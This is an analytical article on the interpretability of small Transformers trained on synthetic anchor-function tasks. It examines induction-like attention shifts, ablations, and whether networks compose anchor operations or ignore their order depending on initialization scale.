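The shift is one place because the key item comes one place after the anchor. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a second anchor, 4, whose key item comes two places after it. The answer to (…, 3, 42, 22, …) is 42, but the answer to (…, 4, 42, 22, …) is 22. They trained a two-layer network with two heads per layer on both kinds of sequence.

One head in the first layer learned to shift by one place and the other by two, and both did so in every test sequence, whichever anchor it contained. Later computation must therefore select the correct shift, based on whether a row has a 3 one place back or a 4 two places back. The second layer again broadcast the key item's row, starting one position later for anchor 4 than for an anchor 3 in the same place.

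When the researchers changed the distance in the data, the distance in the attention pattern changed with it. This is stronger evidence that the shift is linked to the task than a single attention map would be.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Researchers already knew this shift from language models, where a "previous-token head" performs it. This head is half of an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues repeated patterns. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains the circuit with the sequence "a b c a b", where the natural continuation is "c". The previous-token head first adds to each position the identity of the token before it, so the position of "c" also records that "b" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "b" attends to the position preceded by "b" and copies the "c" there.

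The anchor network prepares its rows in the same way but searches them differently. An induction head takes its search term from the current token, so it works for any repeated token, including one that never followed the same token in training. In the identity task, the last token is noise, such as the 20 in the example. It doesn't indicate that the network should look for a position preceded by 3, so that search term has to be in the weights. The broadcast is narrower than induction in this respect. The reading-comprehension task is much closer to an induction task because it repeats one of the anchors at the end.

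*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reads the circuit directly from a network's weights. The network had two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Given a list of items and labels followed by one of the items, it had to output that item's label. Multiplying the weight matrices with the embeddings and position vectors gave the attention score for every possible combination of tokens and positions. The first layer attended to the previous position, based on position alone. The second layer matched the final item with the item that the first layer had attached to each label.

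Muşat and colleagues then studied a simplified network and proved that, under certain assumptions, 19 numbers describe everything that training changes in it. Only three of these grew large, one for each step of the circuit: attaching items to labels, finding the right label and producing it as output. When they let training change only those three, the network learned the task slightly faster than before. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because it shows that the three steps can develop without anything else the network might learn.

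Longer patterns don't necessarily require more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction heads that match any number of preceding tokens, not just one. The training data influence which mechanisms form, as with the anchor network's shifts. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that the formation of induction heads depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the second token follows the first.

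### Which evidence shows cause and effect

The attention maps, cosine similarities and PCA plots are only descriptive. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the first layer's attention weights with hand-written ones. Each position after the first put a weight of 1 on the position before it and 0 on all others. The predictions remained correct, so this exact shift is enough for the rest of the network to produce the answer.

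The paper does not report the accuracy on this test or the number of sequences used. It also does not include the opposite test, in which the researchers would install a wrong pattern, such as a shift of two places, and check that the answers become wrong. It reports no similar replacement for the second layer either. One could take row 6 from a sequence with the key item 57 and insert it, between the layers, into the calculation for the sequence with 42. If the account is right, the answer should change to 57.

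Researchers have tested induction heads more thoroughly. They usually identify these heads by a score. In *What Survives the Reset*, for example, the model reads random tokens followed by an exact repetition, and a head counts as an induction head if its average attention to the correct earlier position exceeds 0.3. Such a score only describes what a head does, so *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also tests the effect of setting the output of all such heads to zero. Language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then fell to chance on an artificial prediction task, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

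*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests how the layers divide the work by removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output while keeping its contribution to the second layer. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first layer's heads contributed to accuracy almost entirely through the second layer. The same test on an anchor network would show whether the shift serves only to prepare the broadcast. Results from small networks may not fully carry over to larger models, where the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The attention maps that Zhang and colleagues published for Llama 2 show similar shifts and broadcasts, but they are only descriptive.

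### The debate about attention as explanation

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how far attention weights explain a model's output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts the early arguments. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often differ from other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights can often produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith altered the weights and found that the largest often didn't mark the information that mattered most to the output. These experiments mostly used LSTM text classifiers with a single attention step, so the results don't transfer directly to Transformers.

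Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how one defines explanation. They too could train models to reach similar predictions with different attention weights, but these weights performed poorly in a further diagnostic test. They concluded that the existence of alternatives does not make the original weights meaningless.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model. The shift and the broadcast are both plausible. The exact-shift test is evidence that the shift is also faithful, but the evidence for the broadcast is only descriptive.

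Even removing heads can mislead, as Kadem and Zheng point out, because another head may do the same thing as the one removed. This could easily happen with anchor functions. Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network, with four layers of twelve heads each, in which all the second-layer heads broadcast in much the same way. Removing any one of them might change nothing, even though the broadcast was essential.

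Two experiments from 2026 seem to have conflicting results. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made four language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model keep track of context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but two of the models showed no significant improvement. In a third, gains at short distances offset losses at long ones. The fourth got worse, though that result comes from only two runs. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the intervention may have been weaker at long distances.

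*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a similar change greatly sped up learning. On one artificial task, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers raised its attention scores at the positions the task requires, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

The results are compatible because the experiments differed. Dangal and Shakya acted on a hypothesis about which tokens matter and changed models after training, whereas the second experiment used the known correct pattern and changed the model during training. Anchor functions resemble the second case, because the researcher knows which positions contain the answer. This makes an attention map easier to interpret than in ordinary text, but the interpretation still needs a test like the exact shift.

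### Removing parts of the network

To find out which components the task requires, Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks with some of them missing. The six components they considered were the residual connection, the linear step (a matrix applied after attention), layer normalization, the feed-forward part, the projection (the final matrix that produces the scores) and the mask. They trained each version five times, starting from different random weights, for 4,000 epochs each time.

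| Components kept | Result in five runs |
|---|---|
| All six | 100% on training and test data every time |
| All except the feed-forward part | 100% on training data, with slight variation on test data |
| Linear step, projection and mask | Very poor generalization every time |
| None | Up to 100% on test data, with large variation |

The second row shows that the task doesn't require a feed-forward part. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) likewise proves that two attention layers with one head each can form an induction head without a feed-forward part. But every network in the table was trained from the start without the missing components, so the complete network may still rely on its feed-forward part to set row 6 apart.

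The last two rows are surprising because the network with three components generalized worse than the network with none. Zhang and colleagues list this among their open questions. The mask may be responsible. Without it, position 5 can attend to position 6 and get the 42 directly. The mask blocks this, and without a residual connection, a position does not keep its own token separate from the information that attention brings in. Adding only the mask to the bare network would test this.

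Differences in width complicate the comparison. Some networks had rows of 400 entries and queries, keys and values of 64 entries, while others used 201 for all four. Networks need equal widths throughout if they lack both the linear step and the projection, but not if they keep both. The last two networks in the table may therefore differ in width as well as in components.

### The stripped-down network works in reverse

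The network with none of the six components is simple enough to write in one line. If X is the input table, A₁ and A₂ are the attention weights of the two layers, and V₁ and V₂ are their value matrices, the output is

A₂A₁XV₁V₂.

In the first layer, position 5 attends to position 6 and receives the 42. Every other position attends to position 5 and receives the 3. There is no residual connection, so the rows lose their original content. Row 5 now contains the 42, and the other rows contain the 3. In the second layer, every position attends to row 5, and the two value matrices together convert its content into the answer.

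The anchor's position thus has to behave differently from all the others, and a simple set of scores can achieve this. Suppose every position gives a high score to the token 3 and a moderate one to the next position, except that the 3 gives itself a low score. Most positions then attend to the 3, while the 3 attends to the number after it. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the trained network uses this arrangement.

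Attention weights are more informative here than in the complete network. The last row of A₂A₁ gives the exact share that each input position contributes to the answer, and information has no other path to the output. In the complete network, residual connections provide other paths, and the feed-forward parts transform the information.

The two networks move information in opposite directions. The complete one carries the 3 forward to position 6 and copies the answer from there, whereas the stripped-down one carries the 42 back to position 5. When both reach 100%, no test of their answers can tell them apart. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that Transformers trained to match brackets also arrive at very different internal solutions. In the anchor networks, erasing a row between the two layers should reveal the difference. The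 complete network should lose the answer if row 6 is erased, and the stripped-down one only if row 5 is erased.

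## Two anchors in a row: what an unseen pair can show

A Transformer can learn to answer pairs of anchors that never occurred together in its training data. It may have learned what each anchor does and apply the two operations in turn, but when the operations are additions, it could also get the same answers in other ways. In the first experiment of this kind, Zhang and colleagues gave the anchors 1, 2, 3 and 4 the operations x + 5, x + 1, x − 2 and x − 5. They trained networks on fifteen of the sixteen ordered pairs and tested them on all sixteen.

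On the fifteen trained pairs, the networks always reached 100% accuracy on new combinations of key item and position. Accuracy on the missing pair was usually lower and rose much later in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generalization on task is harder than generalization on data.

The correct answer for each pair is the key item plus the total in this table:

| First anchor | then 1 (+5) | then 2 (+1) | then 3 (−2) | then 4 (−5) |
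|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (+5) | +10 | +6 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 (+1) | +6 | +2 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 (−2) | +3 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| 4 (−5) | 0 | −4 | −7 | −10 |

The anchor pairs (2, 4) and (3, 3) change the input by the same amount, so a network that confused them would still answer correctly. The later initialization study avoids this because its anchor 4 subtracts 8 instead of 5.

### Additions give the same answer in either order

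Because swapping two additions doesn't change the result, two different anchors give the same total in either order. If (3, 4) is the missing pair, the training data still contain (4, 3), and a network that ignores the order of the anchors will give the correct total of −7. It can do this without learning what anchor 3 or anchor 4 does by itself. It could store ten totals, one for each unordered pair, and answer all sixteen ordered pairs correctly.

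Only the four pairs that repeat an anchor, such as (2, 2), have no mirror image to copy from. If one of these is missing, ignoring the order of the anchors doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues mark the missing pair in a diagram but don't discuss whether its mirror image could have supplied the answer.

A network that has learned a separate contribution for each anchor can work out the total for (3, 4) from three other pairs, without using the mirror image, (4, 3). The total is +10 for (1, 1) and +3 for (3, 1), so replacing anchor 1 with anchor 3 in first place lowers the total by 7. The total for (1, 4) is 0, so the same replacement gives −7 for (3, 4). The experiment can't distinguish this calculation from copying the answer for (4, 3).

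There is good evidence that some networks do ignore the order. In their 2025 extension, Zhang and colleagues removed both orders of one pair from the training data. They then swapped the two anchors in test sequences, leaving the key item and the noise unchanged, and checked whether the output changed. Some networks that did well on trained pairs but poorly on the missing ones still gave the same output for both orders in most cases. These networks had learned that order doesn't matter without learning the correct total. If the training data had included one of the two orders, as it does when only one ordered pair of different anchors is missing, they would probably have answered the other correctly as well.

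The initialization study by Zhang and colleagues also describes networks that learn ten mappings, one for each unordered pair of anchors, instead of four operations. Such a network can give the same wrong answer for both orders of a pair, so an unchanged output after a swap is weak evidence of composition.

Removing both orders from training, as the 2025 study does, prevents this shortcut, as does using operations whose order matters, such as Ali's random reshufflings. With reshufflings, copying the answer for the mirror image would usually be wrong, and the network would also have to apply the two in the right order.

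### The outputs before the final answer

Zhang and colleagues also looked for composition in a network's outputs before the last position. When anchors 2 and 3 follow the key item 64, their ten-layer network outputs 66 at anchor 2 and 63 at anchor 3, then repeats 63 to the end of the sequence. The anchors' assigned operations are +1 and −2, so the final answer of 63 is correct, but the outputs change by +2 and then −3.

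Zhang and colleagues call such a list of changes a mapping sequence. If the key item x is in position i and yₖ is the output at position k, the mapping sequence is

(yᵢ₊₁ − x, yᵢ₊₂ − yᵢ₊₁, …, yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁),

where j is the last position at which the output changes. In the example, this gives (66 − 64, 63 − 66) = (+2, −3). The January 2024 version by Zhang and colleagues works through three pairs:

| Anchors | Assigned operations | Mapping sequence | Total |
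|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | +1, −2 | +2, −3 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | +5, +1 | +10, −4 | +6 |
| (3, 4) | −2, −5 | −4, −3 | −7 |

In each case, the first change is twice the first anchor's operation. The second change applies the second anchor's operation and undoes one of the two applications of the first. For anchors 1 and 2, the output goes up by 5 + 5 = 10 and then changes by 1 − 5 = −4.

The output at the first anchor is therefore the correct answer for a pair that repeats that anchor. For example, 66 is the answer to 64 followed by 2 and 2. At that position the network has no information about the second anchor, because the mask blocks everything after it.

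Zhang and colleagues don't explain the doubling, but it may come from how attention works. Attention weights add up to one, so a row that attends equally to two anchors receives the average of their contributions. To get the correct total, the network has to double that average. For anchors 2 and 3, the average of +1 and −2 is −0.5, and doubling it gives −1. At the position of the first anchor, only that anchor is available, so the average is +1 and the doubled value is +2. This would produce exactly the changes in the table.

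A network that worked this way would add up two contributions regardless of their order, without ever applying one operation to the result of another. It could still be right on a missing pair, even if both orders were absent from training. One could test this conjecture with three copies of anchor 1 in a row. Applying the operation three times adds 15, while doubling the average adds only 10. But the result might be hard to interpret, because the network was never trained on three anchors and could do something else entirely.

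### Why the data cannot settle the intermediate step

A network could add a constant at every first anchor and subtract it at every second one without changing any answer. If it works by adding a fixed amount at each anchor, this is also the only freedom that the training data leave. Let uₐ be the amount for the first anchor a and v_b the amount for the second anchor b. The answer is

x + uₐ + v_b.

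Now take a second network with steps u′ₐ and v′_b that gives the same answers on all the trained pairs. For each of those pairs, u′ₐ + v′_b = uₐ + v_b, which means that

u′ₐ − uₐ = v_b − v′_b.

The left side depends only on the first anchor and the right side only on the second. Fifteen pairs are more than enough to connect all the anchors, so both sides must equal the same constant c for every pair. The second network therefore adds c more than the first network in every first step and c less in every second step.

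Because c also cancels on the missing pair, the training data determine that pair's answer for any network of this form, but not the intermediate value, which depends on c. The network goes from 64 to 65 and then to 63 if c = 0, but it would go from 64 to 165 and then to 63 if c = 100.

The training data don't require an anchor to have the same effect in both places. Assuming that it does would fix c, because the pair (1, 1) adds 10 in total and each step would have to add 5. Other operations leave even more freedom. With reshufflings, the network could recode the intermediate result in any reversible way, as long as the second step undoes the recoding.

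No single constant c fits the pairs (2, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 4). The example of 64 followed by 2 and 3 fits c = 1, since its steps are +2 and −3 instead of +1 and −2, but (1, 2) would require c = 5 and (3, 4) would require c = −2. In the ten-layer network, the change at the second anchor depends on both anchors. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, anchor 3 lowers the output by 3 after anchor 2 but by 7 after anchor 1.

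These outputs also can't be the intermediate values of a network of the form x + uₐ + v_b. The assigned operations give 65 both for 60 followed by anchor 1 and for 64 followed by anchor 2, so the two cases have the same final answer for any given second anchor. A network with fixed second steps must therefore have the same intermediate value in both cases, 65 + c. But the ten-layer network's rule gives an output of 70 in the first case and 66 in the second. So either the network doesn't work in two such steps, or its output at the first anchor isn't the intermediate value.

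### What the earlier outputs can tell

Since only the last output enters the loss, training does not push the output at the first anchor towards 65, 66 or any other number. The final matrix converts the first anchor's row into a number whether or not the calculation uses that number.

The Transformer's design also means that the 66 can't be an input to the calculation of 63, because a position's output comes from its row after the last layer, and no other position can attend to that row. At most, the row for anchor 3 could use a similar result that the row for anchor 2 contained in an earlier layer. So Zhang and colleagues' statement that the second anchor "processes the output from the first anchor" can't be literally true of the outputs they list.

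The number of different mapping sequences is more informative. Zhang and colleagues counted them for networks of four depths, with five runs each, and report these averages per pair:

| Layers | Trained pairs | Missing pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 38.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A four-layer network thus has nearly five different mapping sequences for a typical trained pair, even though its final answers are all correct. A network can evidently solve the task without a consistent set of intermediate outputs. The counts for the missing pair are harder to interpret because a wrong final answer also changes the mapping sequence. Some of the 38.5 sequences therefore probably come from mistakes rather than different routes to the correct answer.

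With ten layers, the network has a single sequence for each pair, including the missing one. It changes every key item by the same amounts, which is good evidence that it isn't storing a separate answer for each key item. But the network could produce one consistent sequence by applying two operations in turn, by doubling an average, or by storing a single total for each unordered pair, and this result doesn't show which it does.

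To find out whether a network uses an intermediate result, researchers would have to change its rows between layers. They could replace the first anchor's row in the calculation for key item 64 with the same row from a sequence whose key item is 65. The final answer should rise from 63 to 64 if later rows rely on a result stored there, and stay at 63 if they get the key item directly from its own row. Repeating this after each layer would also show when the result first appears. Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment for this task.

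### Noise between the two anchors

The working-memory task separates the anchors with noise items. One set of anchors occurs only in first place and another only in second. These are 2 or 3 followed by 4 or 5 in the paper's text, but 1 or 2 followed by 3 or 4 in its figure caption. Both versions have the same structure, with four possible pairs.

Suppose anchor 2 adds 4 and anchor 4 subtracts 5, and the sequence contains 50, 2, 33, 71, 4 and 28 in that order. After anchor 2, a network might output 54 and repeat it for the noise items 33 and 71. At anchor 4, it would change its output to 49 and repeat that value for 28. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of pattern in their trained network and interpret the repeated value as a memory of the intermediate result.

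Repetition doesn't require memory, though. The rows for 33 and 71 can both attend to the 50 and the anchor 2, and the network applies the same weights to both rows, so each could calculate 54 separately without passing it on. The final row could also combine the 50 with both anchors directly, without using the 54.

One could distinguish these possibilities by blocking attention from anchor 4 and all later positions to the 50 and anchor 2. If the answer stays correct, the rows in between must contain the information needed to complete the calculation, though they could hold either the number 54 or separate information about the 50 and anchor 2. If the answer becomes wrong, the network was probably relying on the original items.

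The intermediate value is also less certain here than in the first experiment. Each anchor occurs in only one position, so the assumption that it has the same effect in both positions doesn't apply. The network could output 60 after the first anchor, subtract 11 at the second, and still answer 49.

The task does have an advantage that Zhang and colleagues don't use. Since anchors 4 and 5 never come first, no pair has a mirror image. If researchers trained a network on three of the four pairs, those three would determine the fourth:

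total(3, 5) = total(3, 4) + total(2, 5) − total(2, 4).

A network could then not get the missing pair right by ignoring the order. But training on only three pairs would do little to favor learning separate contributions over learning three totals, so failure would be unsurprising.

### Learning that two anchors have the same effect

In the synonym task, Zhang and colleagues used the anchors 1, 2, 4 and 9. They trained the network on every ordered pair of different anchors except both orders of one pair, (4, 9) and (9, 4). The ten remaining pairs had equal numbers of sequences. The network had trouble with the two missing pairs at every training set size they tried.

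The ten trained pairs contain enough information to answer the missing ones by composition. For additions, the total for (4, 9) is

total(4, 2) + total(1, 9) − total(1, 2),

and the network trained on all three of these pairs. Its failure therefore suggests that it had not learned a separate contribution for each anchor. The better results in the first experiment may have come from mirror images, but the comparison is not clean. That experiment had fifteen trained pairs instead of ten, and they included pairs that repeat an anchor. Composition is also possible without a mirror image, since some networks in the 2025 study did answer pairs that were missing in both orders.

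Zhang and colleagues then added an anchor 3 with the same function as 9. The new training data paired 3 with 1, 2 and 4 in both orders, which brought the number of trained pairs to sixteen. The pairs (4, 9) and (9, 4) were still missing. Once the training set was large enough, the network was accurate on both.

More practice with anchor 9 can't explain this, because the new data contained fewer examples of it. The researchers used 100 sequences for each of the four trained pairs with a 9 and divided the rest equally among the other twelve pairs. A training set of 4,000 sequences therefore had 400 with a 9 and 300 for each of the other pairs. In the original set-up, 1,600 of the 4,000 would contain a 9.

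The natural explanation is substitution. Anchors 3 and 9 have the same effect as each other when paired with 1 or 2, in either order. The network may therefore learn similar embeddings for them and treat (4, 9) like the trained pair (4, 3). Similarly, a person who knew the phrase "leather sofa" and learned from other sentences that a couch is a sofa would understand "leather couch" at once.

The order of learning fits this explanation. The network learned (4, 9) and (9, 4) slightly later than (4, 3) and (3, 4), as expected if it first learned the trained pairs and then transferred the answers. Comparing the embeddings of 3 and 9 throughout training would be a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues list how a network learns synonyms among their open problems.

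If substitution is the right explanation, success on the task is evidence that the network learned an equivalence, but not that it learned to compose anchors. A network could store one total for each trained pair, recognize that 3 and 9 are interchangeable, and answer (4, 9) without learning what anchor 4 does. This is still useful generalization, because the network has to discover the equivalence from the answers alone and no training sequence contains both anchors.

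The six added pairs may also have helped by making it more useful to learn a separate contribution for each anchor and by providing more examples of anchor 4 with different partners. A control experiment could add an anchor 3 whose function differs from that of 9, with the same pairs and the same number of sequences. If the network still learned (4, 9), the greater variety would be enough to explain the improvement. If it failed, the improvement more likely came from the equivalence of 3 and 9.

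One could also train the network on a deliberately wrong total for (4, 3) and (3, 4). A network that relied on substitution would repeat the mistake on (4, 9), while one that combined separate contributions would give the correct total. In their initialization study, Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to mirror images by training a network on a wrong total for (3, 4) and then testing it on (4, 3).

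## A deliberately wrong rule that separates composition from symmetry

In their initialization study, Zhang and colleagues trained Transformers on data with one deliberately wrong total, to find out whether they compose two anchors or copy the answer for the same anchors in the opposite order. The anchors 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for x + 5, x + 1, x − 2 and x − 8. In training, fourteen of the sixteen ordered pairs have the total that composition gives. Composing (3, 4) would subtract 10, but the training answers subtract only 6, and the pair (4, 3) never occurs. If a test sequence contains the key item 50 followed by anchors 4 and 3, the network will answer 40 if it composes the anchors and 44 if it copies from (3, 4).

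Networks with small starting weights tended to answer 40, and networks with larger ones tended to answer 44. With still larger starting weights, deep networks did poorly even on the pairs in their training data.

### Why a wrong total makes the answer informative

With an ordinary missing pair, as in the January 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a network that composes and a network that ignores order give the same answer. Removing both orders tells them apart, but a network that ignores order then has nothing to copy, so its wrong answers don't reveal what it is doing. The wrong total gives each kind of network an answer of its own:

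| Training data | Answer for 50, 4, 3 if the network composes | Answer if it ignores order |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) gives x − 10; (4, 3) missing | 40 | 40 |
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) both missing | 40 | No definite answer |
| (3, 4) gives x − 6; (4, 3) missing | 40 | 44 |

The choice of operations also makes the results easier to interpret. No other pair has a total of −6 or −10, so a network that confused (4, 3) with some third pair would give neither answer. The two answers differ by 4 for every key item, so researchers can score the same outputs against both rules. A network with low scores on both must be doing something else. For example, it may have stored each ordered pair separately and so learned nothing about (4, 3).

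The answer 44 is sensible, even though Zhang and colleagues call composition "reasoning-based" and copying "memory-based". Five pairs of different anchors, such as (1, 2) and (2, 1), occur in training in both orders, and both orders always have the same total. The rule that order doesn't matter therefore fits all the training data, while composition fits fourteen pairs and fails on one. Someone who worked through the data by hand could reasonably conclude that anchors 3 and 4 have a special total of −6 in either order. The experiment shows which pattern a network extends to a new case, and neither extension is an error.

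### Other rules that give 40

An answer of 40 is good evidence that the network has learned a separate contribution for each anchor, because −10 is not the total of any trained pair. But it doesn't show that the network subtracts 8 and then 2. The alternatives from the earlier experiments also give 40: combining three trained totals (total(4, 1) + total(1, 3) − total(1, 1) = −10), doubling an average, or moving a constant from one step to the other. None of them requires 42 as an intermediate value.

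There is a mathematical example of a system that behaves this way without composing anything. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) analyses kernel models, a simpler class of learning method that bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples. If an input has two components, z₁ and z₂, the model's response to a trained combination has the form

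f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

For a new combination, the last term disappears. If z₁ and z₂ are the first and second anchors, f₁₂ could add the extra 4 that turns −10 into −6 for the pair (3, 4), and the model would still give −10 for (4, 3). The theorem doesn't cover Transformers, but it shows that a system can handle the exception and answer 40 by adding up separate values, without applying one operation to the result of another.

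*Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025), which uses the same design with letters for anchors, attributes the non-compositional solution to an exception that leads the model to learn incorrect single operations. Such an error would not normally produce the answer 44. Suppose a model can only add one number for the first anchor and one for the second, and picks the numbers that minimize the squared error over the fifteen trained totals. The exception then distorts several of these numbers, but the total for (4, 3) comes out at −94/9, or about −10.4, which moves the answer slightly away from 44. Copying the answer for the mirror-image pair (3, 4) is a much better explanation.

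### What γ means

The initialization scale is the standard deviation of the random weights at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues set it with an exponent, γ, which they call the initialization rate. For a matrix with d_in inputs, the standard deviation is

d_in^(−γ).

A larger γ therefore means smaller weights. (Ali's γ works the other way, since it multiplies the weights.) Most of the matrices in these networks have 400 inputs, which gives the following values:

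| γ | Standard deviation of the weights | Typical size of a second-layer attention score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.166 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

The last column follows from the definitions. Layer normalization gives the entries of each row entering the second layer a typical size of 1. Each entry of a query is a sum of 400 such numbers, each multiplied by a random weight, so its typical size is 400^(1/2 − γ). The entries of a key have the same typical size. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key divided by √dₖ, so its typical size is 400^(1 − 2γ).

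At γ = 0.8 the scores are almost equal, so each position in the second layer starts by averaging almost evenly over the positions it can attend to. At γ = 0.3 the scores differ so much that softmax puts most of the weight on one or two arbitrary positions. The noise items partly determine which positions get this weight. This dependence might make it easier for the network to tell individual training sequences apart and store their answers, though Zhang and colleagues don't examine this.

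### Three outcomes

If the fifteen trained pairs were equally common, each appeared in 60,000 of the 900,000 training sequences. Key items ranged from 20 to 99. The networks had two to six layers, with one attention head per layer. Training took 210 passes through the data, or about 92,000 weight updates.

For each combination of depth and γ, the researchers measured how often the output for (4, 3) was x − 10 and how often it was x − 6. They plotted each result as a map, with γ on one axis and depth on the other. Small weights favoured x − 10. In one region with larger weights, almost 100% of the outputs were x − 6. With large weights and many layers, accuracy on the trained pairs fell below 90% for new combinations of key item and position, and the researchers shaded these parts of the maps.

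A network could pass the 90% threshold without learning the exception. If it got the other fourteen trained pairs right and always failed on (3, 4), it would score 14/15, or 93%, and would not be shaded. Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy on (3, 4) separately, so some of the networks that answered 40 may have composed without properly learning the exception. These would still be compositional, but less impressive than a network that learned both the general rule and its exception.

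Zhang and colleagues report that the exception also significantly disrupts how networks with small starting weights learn single operations, and makes training unstable at high learning rates. When they varied the learning rate and weight decay more widely, they therefore dropped the exception and left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of training. Leaving out both orders tests whether a network can compose while disrupting training less, but the wrong total is best for identifying what the network does.

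Zhang and colleagues used that gentler test in their 2025 extension. The networks that gave the same output for both orders without learning the correct total had starting weights in the lower part of the middle range. In the upper part, networks often gave different outputs for the two orders, as expected if they had stored each ordered pair separately. So as the starting weights grow, what networks learn seems to shift from separate anchors to unordered pairs, then to ordered pairs, and finally to individual training cases.

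Other settings can move the boundaries. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* reports that training a network to make a prediction at every position, as is usual for language models, leads it to learn composition at a starting scale where one would expect the symmetric solution. Ali, whose task has random reshufflings and no exception, found that moderate starting weights produced composition more reliably than the smallest ones.

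### The best of nine learning rates

The maps show the best accuracy across several learning rates, not the accuracy of a typical network. For each depth, γ and random seed, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with nine learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.0003. They kept the highest accuracy for x − 10 and, separately, the highest for x − 6, then averaged each over three seeds. The two numbers for one point on the maps can therefore come from different networks, and the researchers selected both by performance on the same pair they were testing.

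This can make a solution look much more common than it is. Suppose that one training run in five composes perfectly and the others never do. The best of nine runs would then be perfect with probability

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87,

so the map would show about 87% where the average run scores 20%. If another fifth of the runs copied the mirror image, the other map would show 87% as well. Nor are the nine learning rates interchangeable, because higher rates favour composition according to the same study. The best score for x − 10 may often come from the top of the range, and the best score for x − 6 from the bottom.

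Selection can't create a clean contrast between the maps, however. Where one map is close to 100% and the other is close to zero, none of the 27 networks at that point did well on the second rule, even though any one of them could have raised the second map's score. The main finding, that the two rules prevail at different starting scales, therefore holds despite this objection wherever the contrast is clean. The maps can still hide how many networks followed neither rule. A table of all 27 results at a few points would show this.

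### Four rules or ten

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the number of rules a network has to learn. Composition takes four rules, one for each anchor, plus the exception for (3, 4). Ignoring order takes ten, one for each unordered pair, with no exception, because (4, 3) never occurs in training and the network can give anchors 3 and 4 a total of −6. Treating every ordered pair separately takes fifteen.

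In this account, a network with small weights starts with little capacity, has to build up more during training, and reaches the solution that requires the least. A network with larger weights can easily fit ten rules. One with very large weights can store the answer to each training sequence, so it doesn't need to find a pattern. The slides *Initialization Is Critical to Reasoning Ability of Transformer* (Zhang, 2024) present the same three cases.

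The count of four assumes that an anchor has the same effect in first and second place, which the training data don't require. If the network learns an anchor's effects in the two places separately, there are eight numbers, one of them redundant because a constant can move between the two steps. The remaining seven plus the exception make eight, which is much closer to ten.

Some rules may also not be as easy for a network to learn as others. To add 5 to any number, the network has to represent numbers in a way that makes addition possible, whereas it can store a list of answers without such a representation. But the lists are long, because ten unordered pairs and 80 key items make 800 combinations to store.

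Changing the number of anchors would test the explanation. With m anchors, composition needs m rules and one exception, while ignoring order needs m(m + 1)/2 rules. Both counts are 3 for two anchors, but they are 5 and 10 for four anchors, and 9 and 36 for eight. If the number of rules matters, composition should extend to larger starting weights as the number of anchors grows. Both the initialization study and its extension used four anchors throughout, and Zhang and colleagues present the link between low complexity and composition as a hypothesis.

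### Where the anchors meet the key item

To see how the solutions differ inside the network, Zhang and colleagues compared two-layer networks with γ = 0.5, which ignore order, and γ = 0.8, which compose. They gave each network the key item 99 followed by anchors 4 and 3, and traced the largest attention weights.

In the network that ignores order, the first layer combines information about both anchors at the last position. The second layer then brings the key item there, and the residual connection adds it to the anchor information. The network therefore identifies the pair before it uses the key item, and it can easily treat (3, 4) and (4, 3) alike because the two anchors arrive together. The researchers plotted the rows after first-layer attention for 10,000 sequences using t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together, and the two orders of each pair fell into the same cluster.

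In the network that composes, the first layer brings the key item to the anchors instead. One anchor's row now contains 99 and a 4, and the other contains 99 and a 3. The second layer copies both rows to the last position, where the network combines them into the answer.

This second pattern is less like a chain of steps than the word "composition" suggests. The 99 goes to each anchor separately, and neither anchor depends on the other's result. This parallel scheme is enough for additions, because the network only needs to add two contributions. The attention weights are also compatible with another scheme, in which the first anchor's row contains the finished result of the first step, 91, and the other row only encodes the instruction to subtract 2 from it.

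Zhang and colleagues looked for that intermediate result in the network that composes. They compared different inputs' second-layer value vectors at the position of the first anchor, which contain the information that position can pass on. The vectors were similar for inputs that should give the same result after the first step under the assigned operations. For example, 30 with anchor 1 and 34 with anchor 2 should both give 35.

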